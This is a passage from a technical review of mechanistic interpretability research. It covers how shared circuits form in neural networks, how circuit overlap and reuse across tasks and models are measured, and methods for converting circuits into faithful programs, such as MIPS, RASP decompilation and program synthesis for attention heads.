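Christensen and colleagues think that networks form shared representations because they save space. Suppose 20 kinds of text depend on a common mechanism that takes 10 dimensions to represent, and each kind needs 5 more of its own. A network that represents the mechanism separately for each kind uses 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions in total, while one that represents it once uses 10 + 20 × 5 = 110. Both arrangements allow the same predictions, and the saving grows with the number of kinds.

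A small artificial dataset was built to test whether training would find the compact arrangement. Every sequence combined one of eight "languages" with one of three functions that produced strings of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. One function wrote the symbols in threes, with the third usually equal to the sum of the first two modulo 3. Another rarely wrote the same symbol twice in a row, and the last drifted between periods that each favoured one symbol. The language turned the symbols into tokens, using tokens common to all languages 80 percent of the time and its own private tokens otherwise. Runs of blank tokens stood in for the formatting instruction.

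The researchers trained one transformer in which each layer could read only the current token and the seven before it, and another with dense attention, meaning that it could read the whole sequence so far. The two predicted the data almost equally well, both within about 0.0008 nats (a unit of prediction error) of the best possible loss. When the researchers repeated the three tests at the blanks, the first transformer passed the composition test in 99 percent of trials and the second in only 9 percent.

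The dense-attention model stored very little at the blanks. Once the researchers hid the description, it passed only 8 percent of the time, even when its prompt specified the right function and language. It had less need to store anything there because it could normally attend to the earlier description, whereas the other model had to pass the information along before it moved out of reach.

Christensen and colleagues tested only the blanks, so they warn against concluding that the dense-attention model had no reusable representation. They also say the experiment doesn't establish that shared structure in data produces the similar representations in language models. Another weakness is that the first model had eight layers and the second had four, so the reading window was not the only difference. Because the two models learned from the same data, the data alone can't account for the result.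 Shared structure may make a common representation useful, but the architecture seems to affect whether it ends up where people can find and edit it.

Other evidence also suggests that the training data matters. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which the mixture of simple and complex sentences determined whether models learned grammatical rules or superficial shortcuts. In others, models could systematically combine only concepts that had appeared in varied contexts. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) presents a method for tracing circuits back to the training examples that contributed to them. The method works on models trained on ordinary text, where nobody has arranged for functions and languages to combine neatly.

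### Limited room and costly connections

Saving 190 dimensions matters only if the network needs them for something else. A model with thousands of unused dimensions could keep 20 copies of a mechanism and predict just as well.

Sharing also has a cost, because each task must send its inputs to the common circuit and collect the result. Return to the general adder that needs 200 units of squared weight, and suppose that every task needs another 50 units of connections to use a shared one. For ten tasks, separate adders cost 2,000 units and a shared adder costs 200 + 10 × 50 = 700. But if the function needs only 20 units, ten copies cost 200 and sharing costs 520. In general, with n tasks, a function of cost C and connections of cost r per task, sharing is cheaper when

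r < C · (1 − 1/n)

The smaller a function is, the less a network saves by sharing it, which weakens the case for small shared functions. A rule that takes one neuron is small enough to duplicate, so the strongest candidates for reuse are functions that are large compared with the connections they need.

Biologists have asked a related question about why brains and cells have separate parts. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon simulated the evolution of small logic circuits with two alternating goals:

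goal 1 = (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

goal 2 = (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

With a single fixed goal, evolution usually produced circuits whose wiring had no clear divisions. When Kashtan and Alon switched between two goals every 20 generations, the circuits developed two XOR parts, each true when exactly one of its inputs is true, that fed a third part. A few mutations could change the third part from AND to OR. Kashtan and Alon called this way of switching goals "modularly varying goals". It worked because the two goals shared their components, and switching between unrelated goals did not have the same effect.

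A language model's tasks also share components, but the model has to perform all of them at once. Gradient descent combines updates from many examples instead of training for one goal at a time, so a circuit that is easy to change from AND to OR has no obvious advantage in ordinary training.

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson kept the goal fixed and evolved small networks to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image. When they selected only for performance, the networks showed little modularity. When they also selected for fewer or shorter connections, the networks became much more modular, often with separate parts for the two halves, and adapted faster to new tasks. Gao and colleagues apply a similar pressure in their weight-sparse transformers by limiting connections directly.

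Ordinary training does not favour small shared functions, and weight decay is a poor substitute for a penalty on each connection. Weight decay penalises the square of each weight. If four neurons carry the same signal, a later neuron can receive it through one weight of 1, for a penalty of 1, or through four weights of 0.25, for a total penalty of 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Weight decay therefore favours many weak connections over one strong one, so a network can have small weights overall and still be heavily entangled. A fixed penalty per connection would favour the single strong connection.

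Neither evolutionary experiment is good evidence for reuse within a network. Kashtan and Alon's circuits kept their XOR parts when the goal changed, which is reuse over time. But each circuit contained two XOR parts, one for X and Y and one for Z and W. Sharing a single XOR would have required extra wiring to bring both pairs of inputs to the same place. Penalising connections encourages separate parts because it discourages wiring between them, and it may encourage duplicates for the same reason.

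### How mechanisms form is still an open question

The most direct reason to expect reuse is therefore that the data has shared structure and the network has somewhat limited capacity. The evidence for this in language models is indirect, and it isn't clear how the five causes interact. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether training minimises some precise kind of complexity, and whether the features and circuits people find would follow from that.

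Biderman and colleagues argue that the field has mostly neglected whether a circuit appears in other training runs and why it develops. Researchers typically describe a circuit in one finished model. When researchers have compared several stages of training, the general mechanism has tended to stay the same while the neurons involved changed. This would suit someone who wants to write a module once and use it in many models, although they would have to find its location again in each one.

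Some tidy parts may also have no current use. Neurons that respond to a single category, such as one kind of animal, once looked like natural units for understanding image networks. Biderman and colleagues describe later research which found that these neurons harmed performance and were left over from early training. Extracting them as modules would have preserved parts that made the network worse.

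Experiments on training could separate the possible causes of sharing. In one that Biderman and colleagues recommend as a model, researchers noticed that a language model suddenly developed internal grammatical structure shortly before it became better at grammar. They changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it helped cause the improvement. A similar experiment on reuse could vary how many tasks need the same function while keeping the network's size and the total number of examples fixed. If sharing depends on the space it saves, a shared circuit should replace separate copies as the number of tasks grows, and smaller networks should make this switch with fewer tasks.

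## How much circuitry different tasks share

To run that experiment, researchers would have to tell whether two tasks share a circuit or have separate copies of it. The easiest method is to count the parts that the two circuits have in common, but the count is also the easiest result to misread. Researchers can also run one task's circuit on the other task, or intervene on a shared part to see whether it does the same job in both.

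### Counting parts

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index. If A and B are the sets of parts in two circuits, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. In indirect-object identification, the model is given a prompt such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". In Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. The two circuits share 25 attention heads, while 4 others appear only in the first and 3 only in the second, so 25 of the 32 heads (78%) are shared. Random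 sets of 29 and 28 heads from the model's 384 would share only about two on average.

Two pairs of circuits can have the same Jaccard index even if they overlap in different ways. If a circuit of 4 parts lies entirely inside a circuit of 12, the index is 4/12, or 0.33. Two circuits of 6 parts that share 3 also score 3/9, or 0.33. Only in the first case could one task be using the other's whole circuit as a component. Dividing the number of shared parts by the size of the smaller circuit distinguishes the two cases, giving 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

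The size of the unit matters even more. An MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons. Suppose two tasks each depend on 80 of them, with none in common. The index for this block is 0 if researchers count neurons and 1 if they count blocks.

### A mechanism for choosing between names or colours

Merullo and colleagues also worked out what the shared heads do. In the example with Anna and Tom, the circuit has three steps:

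1. Some heads detect that "Tom" has occurred before.
2. Inhibition heads use this to mark "Tom" as a token to avoid.
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Anna", and copy it to the output.

In Colored Objects, mostly the same heads detect the repeated object and copy the colour. But in the middle step, instead of inhibition heads, the model relies on heads that direct the mover heads to the object the question is about.

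GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6 percent of the Colored Objects questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three colours given. The inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colours alike. So the researchers forced the three inhibition heads, and one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and the model made no new mistakes.

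The jump in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong. Once they did, the one score-lowering head was enough to bring accuracy to 78.1 percent. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence that the connection between the two groups of heads can work in both tasks. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the score of the right one, as Merullo and colleagues expected from their work on names. Without the intervention, however, GPT-2 Medium makes good use of this connection in only one of the tasks.

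### Running one task's circuit on another

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested transfer more directly. They trained a model with 58 million parameters on ten string-editing operations, such as copying, reversing, and swapping the first and last symbols. For each operation, they pruned the model to a small circuit of neuron activations and froze the rest at their averages. Then they ran each circuit on the other operations.

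On the swap task, the copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64, which might suggest that swapping and copying have a lot of machinery in common. But consider the string A B C D E:

| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D E |
| Swap | E B C D A |

A circuit that can only copy gets the three middle symbols right without swapping anything. When the researchers scored only the positions where the two outputs differ, faithfulness fell to 0.01.

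The circuits for swapping and for repeating a string could also copy, the repeat circuit with 90 percent accuracy, but the copy circuit could not swap or repeat. The copy circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others, so copying may well be a component of the larger operations.

Overlap between circuits poorly predicted how well they worked on other tasks. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, yet did worse on other tasks than most circuits. Some overlap is also expected by chance, because the circuits were large. The biggest kept 39 percent of the activations, and two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.24.

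Combining circuits sometimes produced a new ability. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do the "echo" task, which repeats the last symbol of a string, but a circuit containing the parts of both got 78 percent right. This suggests that the model's parts can be recombined, although a combined circuit also leaves more of the model running, which could itself improve accuracy. Combining circuits also sometimes weakened an existing ability. The reverse circuit reversed up to 96 percent of strings correctly, but only 45 percent when combined with the swap circuit.

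Failures of transfer in this test are hard to interpret. When Mondorf and colleagues ran the copy circuit on a swap prompt, they held the rest of the model at its averages from copy prompts. Those averages could contain the instruction to copy, so the frozen parts may have caused the circuit to copy. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit's behaviour depends on the parts of the model it leaves out as well as the parts it includes.

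### Parts that every task needs

A part can appear in two circuits because both tasks use the same algorithm, or because the model needs that part for almost everything it does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, argue that earlier research on reuse, including the studies of coloured objects and string edits, did not separate these explanations. To separate them, they compared six tasks in five models. Some of the tasks had little in common, such as addition and school science questions.

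For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the most important 10 percent of parts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that made this selection in at least half the examples. They then removed circuits and calculated a specificity gap:

gap = (accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost by removing each other task's circuit)

A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. Li and Subramani ran this analysis twice, first with circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, then with circuits made of single MLP neurons. Each cell below has two figures, one from each of two methods of scoring importance.

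| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

When circuits were made up of attention heads and MLP blocks, damaging one task's circuit had nearly the same effect as damaging another's. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of which were MLP blocks, half of all the MLP blocks in the model. Of the three shared heads, one seemed mostly inactive, attending to the token that marks the start of the text, while the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. These 17 parts would make a poor module because they are a large part of the model and have no single function.

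By contrast, the neuron-level circuits for different tasks had little overlap, but circuits for the same task also varied greatly. If two addition problems share few important neurons, we can't infer much about reuse from a low overlap between addition and another task. The neuron counts also left out attention heads, which provide the best evidence of sharing.

Addition was an exception among the circuits made of heads and blocks. When Li and Subramani compared its circuit with each other task's circuit and removed only the parts exclusive to addition, the model lost 95 percent of its accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. This makes arithmetic a more promising candidate for replacement than most functions, but it isn't evidence that other tasks reuse the addition circuit.

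Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a shared core that models use to judge text. Language models often grade text, and the same model may grade it differently on a scale of 1 to 5 than with a yes or no. The researchers traced a circuit for each format and took the parts common to both. Removing this core ruined the models' judgements. To check that they hadn't simply broken the models, the researchers also asked factual questions, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads and blocks.

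In four of the five models, removing the core did no more damage to factual knowledge than removing random parts, and often did less. This is a lenient standard, because removing random parts can do severe damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the core cut accuracy on clinical questions from 78 to 48 percent, while removing random parts cut it to about 20 percent. The random sets could include early MLP blocks, which everything later in the model depends on. The result was clearer in Gemma-3-27B, where the core was only three MLP blocks and removing them left clinical accuracy essentially unchanged. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the core did more damage than removing random parts, so its judgement and knowledge depend on some of the same parts.

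### Whether the circuits themselves hold up

Measurements of sharing are reliable only if the circuits being compared are identified well. Earlier researchers had proposed statistical tests of whether a circuit is necessary, sufficient and minimal. Li and Subramani add that a circuit should be consistent across examples and specific to its task. Neither of their two kinds of circuit met both requirements. A preliminary test with sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons gave much the same result.

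Circuit searches work best in networks where the correct circuit is already known. Mondorf and colleagues wrote four of their string operations in RASP and compiled them into transformer weights, and their search found every neuron in the compiled circuits. Results in trained models are more mixed. Feldhus and colleagues recovered nearly all of the judgement signal with at most 200 connections in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, but almost none in two others, both in Gemma-3-12B. A circuit can also be sufficient for a task without including every part the model uses. The search by Mondorf and colleagues isn't guaranteed to find all of those parts, and it selected noticeably different neurons when they set the removed activations to zero instead of to averages.

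Li and Subramani found that the choice of scoring method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. When they used two methods to find the circuit for the same task, the results had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23 for heads and blocks. When they used one of the methods on two different tasks, the index was 0.56. A claim that two tasks share 78 percent of their circuitry means little without the method, the unit, and a comparison with unrelated tasks.

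### The same head in another task

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying what a shared head does. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads "The capital city of Japan is", one head's output translates to "cities". The researchers compared prompts that give an instruction with prompts that give examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On average across 17 tasks, 73 percent of these heads were common to both kinds of prompt.

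Their criterion for such a head was loose, since one of its top ten words had to match a list of words for the task in only 10 percent of the prompts. But they also tested the heads' function by recording their average output and inserting it into a prompt containing only "Japan:". Outputs from both styles raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. This is good evidence that the heads do the same job in both styles, although the two styles are ways of asking for the same task and so don't test whether different tasks share heads.

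The head that produced "cities" in one task produced "companies" when the model had to name a product's maker. If the head names whatever kind of thing the prompt asks for, it performs the same function in both tasks, just as an induction head performs one function while outputting different words in different texts. To establish reuse, researchers need to find the same relation between input and output across tasks, even if the outputs differ.

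In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) kept the facts in the prompt fixed and changed only the task. Each prompt stated whether each of three connections between points was present, then asked for one of these three facts. They subtracted a model's average early activations when asked for fact 1 from its average early activations when asked for fact 2. They added this difference to the activations for a prompt that still asked for fact 1, and also made the reverse edit. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B switched to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed.

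Two later heads changed with them. In Gemma, fact 2's share of the first head's response to the facts rose by 79 percentage points, and its share of the second head's response rose by 97. Someone who had studied these heads only on the first task might have written a module that reports fact 1, and it would have failed on the second. A better description has two inputs:

```
return facts[requested]
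```

This version might suit both tasks, but its interface has to include the model's internal signal for the task, which isn't visible in the list of facts. The heads are also a small part of the mechanism. Restoring either head's original output reversed less than 2 percent of the change in the answer scores.

The same change in a head's output also affected later parts differently in different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett estimated how a later head responds to an earlier one and tested their estimates on a separate change to the facts. Using the estimate for the current task instead of an average over both tasks reduced the squared error by 53.6 percent in Gemma, but only 5.0 percent in Qwen. An extracted module with small errors might therefore be harmless in one task and damaging in another, so testing it on a single task isn't enough.

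An intervention can also lose much of its effect on a new task. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long sequences of the symbols B and C, and found heads that made its preference between two answer words depend on how many of each symbol the sequence contained. They then tested whether the same heads mattered when the model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and had to say which state had more support.

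Removing eight heads chosen on the symbols lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 15.2 points for heads chosen on the reports themselves and 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers. About half of the effect carried over. But both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", and Li and colleagues say they can't tell whether the heads weigh evidence or only help write the answer.

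Their other results make the second explanation hard to dismiss. Heads chosen with one pair of answer words still accounted for 77 percent of the effect of the symbol counts when the answers changed to "yes" and "no", but for only 38 percent with "cat" and "dog". A fixed set of heads met strict thresholds for both removing and restoring the effect in only 6 percent of 1,024 combinations of symbol order and answer words, though weaker effects could still exist in the rest. Even so, an engineer could not assume that a part found with one set of prompts would play the same role with another.

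### The same algorithm in different models

A module would be more valuable if it worked in several models. Comparing individual heads can't show whether it would, because head 12 in one model doesn't correspond to head 12 in another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what that algorithm is.

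One way to test whether two models use the same algorithm for a task is to make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit for that task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. A model's internal activations are then compared with those of its own variant and those of the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, the other model's activations should be more similar about half the time, and the score is close to 1. If the variant's activations are always more similar, the score is 0.

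Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. Four sorted the numbers and two relied on counting. The sorting algorithms scored an average of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting ones, so the test also picks up partial similarity.

They then applied it to indirect-object identification in two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Average scores within the families were 0.73 and 0.92, but the average between them was only 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. The result also supports Nanda's modest version of universality, in which similar models learn similar circuits. A module written for a small Pythia model might be a good starting point for a larger one but would probably misdescribe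 what GPT-2 does, even though both solve the task. The test can't show that the module would work, because similar activations don't guarantee a compatible interface.

### The reuse that a module needs

Replacing a circuit for a single task doesn't require reuse, because an engineer could switch the module on only when the model does that task. Reuse matters when one module has to serve several tasks, which is where most of the promised savings would come from. The module must then compute the same function in all of them, so that the same inputs, including any signal about the task, always give the same output.

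Two tasks that use the same parts of a network don't necessarily share a reusable function, since they can depend on the same MLP block for unrelated reasons. Tasks can also share a function without sharing parts. For example, a single piece of code could replace duplicate adders in different layers. A circuit that transfers to a second task is better evidence of a shared function, provided that the tasks require different outputs and the frozen parts of the network don't supply the answer.

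The most convincing test would be to describe what a circuit does in one task, then use that description, unchanged, to predict the circuit's output in another. The description would have to be precise enough to run as a program. Merullo and colleagues came closest when they used the circuit for names to predict how mover heads would respond to colours, but they predicted only the direction of the change. The code-writing experiments by Christensen and colleagues did not identify a circuit to test in this way.

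## Whether a circuit can become a faithful program

Once a description of a circuit runs as a program, researchers can give the program and the network the same inputs and count how often they agree. They can also replace part of the network with the program, then called a surrogate program, and measure how much worse the network performs. People have worked out a few circuits by hand, such as induction heads and the clock method for modular addition, but each one took a lot of effort. Extracting thousands of circuits would require a method that finds the programs automatically. Existing methods for this work best on small networks that do a single task.

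### From recurrent networks to Python

Michaud and colleagues published one of the early automatic methods in 2024 and called it MIPS, for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. It works on recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and keep what they need to remember in a vector called the hidden state:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current input, hᵢ the hidden state, yᵢ the output, and f and g are small MLPs. MIPS has four steps:

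1. It trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest one that gets every test answer right.
2. It simplifies the weights without changing the outputs. This is possible because a network can stretch or rotate its hidden state in one place and undo the change in another, so many sets of weights compute the same function.
3. It records the hidden states on many examples and checks whether they form a few tight clusters or lie on a regular grid. If they do, it replaces each hidden state with a few bits or whole numbers.
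4. It writes f and g as lookup tables, searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables, and puts the formulas in a loop.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each value equals 1.5k + 0.2, with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. The network is storing the whole number k, which MIPS can use from then on.

For a task with bits, take parity, which asks whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The hidden states could form two clusters, one for even and one for odd. If we call them 0 and 1, the table for f is:

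| State before | Input | State after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result depends only on the sum of the state and the input, which gives a short program:

```
state = 0
for x in bits:
    state = (state + x) % 2
    output(state)
```

MIPS produced a program with 100 percent accuracy for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, did so for 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. This comparison is now out of date, and it was uneven even then because GPT-4 Turbo saw one list of ten numbers and the list it should turn into in each of three attempts, while the recurrent networks trained on millions of examples.

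The 30 tasks that MIPS failed are more informative, because the networks had solved all of them. Michaud and colleagues had removed any task that their recurrent networks could not learn perfectly, so in each case the network had a working method that MIPS could not turn into a program. Some hidden states were too noisy to fall on a grid, which put wrong entries in the lookup table. A few of these were enough to stop the search for an exact formula, even if a person could see what the formula should be. On other tasks, such as finding the majority, the network stored a continuous quantity, which does not form clusters.

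### Rewriting a transformer exactly

A transformer's residual stream adds together the outputs of many parts, so there is no single hidden state to convert. The decompilation method of Huang and colleagues first separates these outputs. Before the first layer, the stream at each position is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, both computed from such sums, so it expands into four terms, as (a + b)(c + d) does. One term compares tokens with tokens, one compares positions with positions, and two compare tokens with positions. Each term becomes a line of a RASP program. The attention head's output then adds new terms to the stream, so scores in the next layer expand into many more terms.

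Layer normalisation, the step in each layer that divides the stream by its standard deviation, is the obstacle to an exact expansion. The divisor changes with every input, so it can't be multiplied out in advance. Huang and colleagues replace it with a fixed number, trained to disturb the model's predictions as little as possible. They prove that if this replacement leaves the model's outputs unchanged, a RASP program that computes the same outputs exists and can be read off the weights.

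Such a program is faithful but useless to a reader, because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. A model with one layer of four heads that finds the most frequent token in a string became a program of 56 lines, and a model with four such layers for the same task became one of 16,201,616 lines.

The researchers therefore prune the program, using trainable switches to find lines they can remove or replace with constants. They also try to replace the remaining matrices with named operations, such as "the key equals the query". Both programs for finding the most frequent token shrank to three lines.

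They accept a shortened program if it matches the model on at least 90 percent of inputs. A match requires the same prediction at every position that counts. If each answer has 50 tokens and errors are independent, the program has to agree with the model on about 99.8 percent of tokens to match 90 percent of answers.

One of the extracted programs handles brackets nested up to four deep. The model reads part of a string and has to name everything that could come next, including the end of the string. The program amounts to this:

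```
shares = aggregate(select(every position so far), tokens)
"(" is allowed if shares["("] - shares[")"] < 4 * shares[start]
")" is allowed if shares["("] > shares[")"]
the end is allowed if shares["("] == shares[")"]
```

Every string begins with a start marker. After `( ( )`, the marker makes up a quarter of the tokens so far, opening brackets half and closing brackets a quarter. The share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by a quarter, which equals the share of the single start marker, so one bracket is still open. The model may therefore open another bracket or close this one, but it can't end the string yet.

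The program compares the difference between the shares of opening and closing brackets with the start marker's share. In a string of 100 tokens with 50 opening and 49 closing brackets, both are only 0.01, so the program still finds one open bracket. The bracket circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse model also averaged over tokens, but it compared the average with a fixed threshold and failed on long lists.

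The last three lines of the program are partly a human interpretation. In the extracted version, a small fitted network turns the shares into answers, and Huang and colleagues worked out the rules by examining the network's outputs on sample inputs. Their program for copying a string without repeated tokens needed no such interpretation because it consists entirely of named operations. That program is the induction algorithm.

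Decompilation succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a model worked on inputs longer than those in training, and on 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by simple rules) that a model had learned at every tested length. It failed where no model generalised to longer inputs, as the conjecture about short RASP programs would suggest, but some of the other failures have a different cause. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for 3, where the model depended on the changing divisor. Brackets three deep are no harder to describe than brackets four deep, so the method probably missed a simple algorithm.

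The researchers also took six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs but bad on long ones, and looked for short programs that matched them on the short inputs alone. The method found such programs for three of the models and none for the other three. The three programs it found did not match their models on longer inputs, so they could not explain why the models failed there.

Training models from different random starting points gave a more encouraging result for reusing modules. Ten models trained to find the most frequent token had seven different pruned structures, but all ten gave the same program. On a harder copying task, the seven models that the researchers could decompile gave four different programs. In the same comparison, they could also decompile two models that didn't generalise well, so the link between decompilability and generalisation isn't perfect.

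### Transformers designed to be read

Much of the work in decompilation is separating the signals that an ordinary transformer mixes. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoid the mixing by changing the architecture. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Each part of the network appends its result to the list instead of adding it to what is already there, so nothing gets overwritten or blended.

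Attention heads can only copy a number from one position to another, and each small MLP normally reads just two numbers. At first, every part takes a weighted mixture of its possible inputs, which lets gradient descent adjust the choice. During training, a setting called the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, which pushes each mixture towards a single input, so that by the end every part reads from a definite place.

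The researchers then convert the parts to code one at a time. For each head, they test whether it always reads from a fixed number of positions back, or picks the largest or smallest of the recent values. For each MLP, a program searches for a formula that fits its inputs and outputs. They start at the final output and work backwards, substituting the code for each part until only the original inputs remain.

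One model learned to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. With x for the current bit and y for the previous one, the extracted code computes

v = 3.57 · (y − 0.41) · (x − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y

(The code in fact reads y from two heads that do the same thing, with weights of 0.10 and 0.07.) Multiplying this out gives

output ≈ 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01

For the four possible inputs, the formula gives the following values:

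| x | y | Extracted code | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.01 | 0 |

The simplified formula that Zhang and colleagues report, x + y − 2xy, is exactly right for the task but is no longer an exact copy of the network. The hundredths dropped in simplifying don't matter here, but someone who replaces part of a larger network has to decide whether such differences are noise or something that later layers use.

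The extracted programs got perfect accuracy on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't handle. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, so the results give little indication of how often real tasks have such rules. On one remaining task, a simulation of magnetic motion, accuracy was only 2 percent.

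The architecture also affects which program the model learns. A model trained to output the larger of the last two numbers usually computed it with an MLP. When the researchers removed the MLPs, it learned an attention head that copied the larger number instead. This helps someone who wants a particular kind of program, but it also makes a program extracted from a Discrete Transformer poor evidence of what an ordinary transformer does on the same task. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that combining information from many positions may take more layers as the input gets longer, which would be a serious handicap for a language model.

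### Writing programs for a language model's heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used a language model to write programs that approximate the attention heads of other, ordinary language models. They recorded each head's attention patterns on simple children's stories. They then wrote a prompt that summarised the strongest links between tokens and asked for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the head's attention pattern. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, wrote the programs for the final library. The researchers ran each function, showed the code-writing model where the function had done best and worst, asked for one revision, and kept whichever version fitted better on new sentences. Programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

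They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention pattern:

similarity = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

where A is the share of attention that the head gives to a token, Â is the share that the program gives it, and the sums run over all pairs of positions. Suppose a head gives three tokens shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a program gives everything to the first. The smaller values add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, for a similarity of 54 percent. The measure is therefore somewhat harsh, because the program put 70 percent of the attention in the right place.

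With the best program chosen for each head, the mean similarity was 69 percent in GPT-2, 74 percent in TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79 percent in Llama-3B. A score of 79 percent means about 88 percent of the attention was in the right place. The paper's appendix gives lower means, 61 percent for GPT-2 and 67 percent for TinyLlama, without explaining the difference. The programs fitted worst on BERT, an older model whose heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

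A high average doesn't necessarily mean the programs capture much of interest. Many heads are mostly idle and attend to the first token, so a program that always attends there fits them very well. In GPT-2, such programs dominated the early layers.

#### Replacing the heads

Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with programs in place of the heads' attention patterns, starting with the heads the programs fitted best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on the children's stories rose by as little as 16 percent on average across the three models other than BERT. Judging this result requires knowing what would have happened without the programs, and the researchers made two comparisons.

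In one comparison, the researchers gave each head a program from the wrong category, for example one that follows grammar in place of one that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent after they had replaced only 5 to 10 percent of the heads. This shows that it matters where the heads attend, but it is a weak baseline because the wrong program is worse than no head at all. A head that normally attends to the first token adds little to the residual stream. If a wrong program makes it attend to other words, it copies their contents into the stream, and later layers receive information that should not be there. The categories were also less distinct than the researchers intended, and failed their own check in all three models.

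Deletion is a better comparison, because it removes the head's contribution without adding anything harmful. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs gave lower perplexity than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two gave visibly different results only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. TinyLlama could do without those heads, so the small rise in perplexity up to that point is not evidence that the programs did the heads' job.

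The researchers could report how much of the heads' effect the programs recover. Suppose that deleting a group of heads raises the prediction error by 0.20, and replacing them with programs raises it by 0.15. The programs have then recovered only a quarter of what the heads contributed, even though an increase of 0.15 may look small. If deleting a group of heads doesn't raise the error, there is no effect to recover, and we should leave that group out of the average.

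Hayes and colleagues also tested the models on multiple-choice questions and found that replacing 30 to 40 percent of the heads with programs did little harm. They conclude that programs can almost completely capture what those heads do. This seems too strong, because on the same questions, deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them, up to roughly half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Llama-3B provides the best evidence that the programs preserve something that deletion loses.

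#### Where a head looks and what it copies

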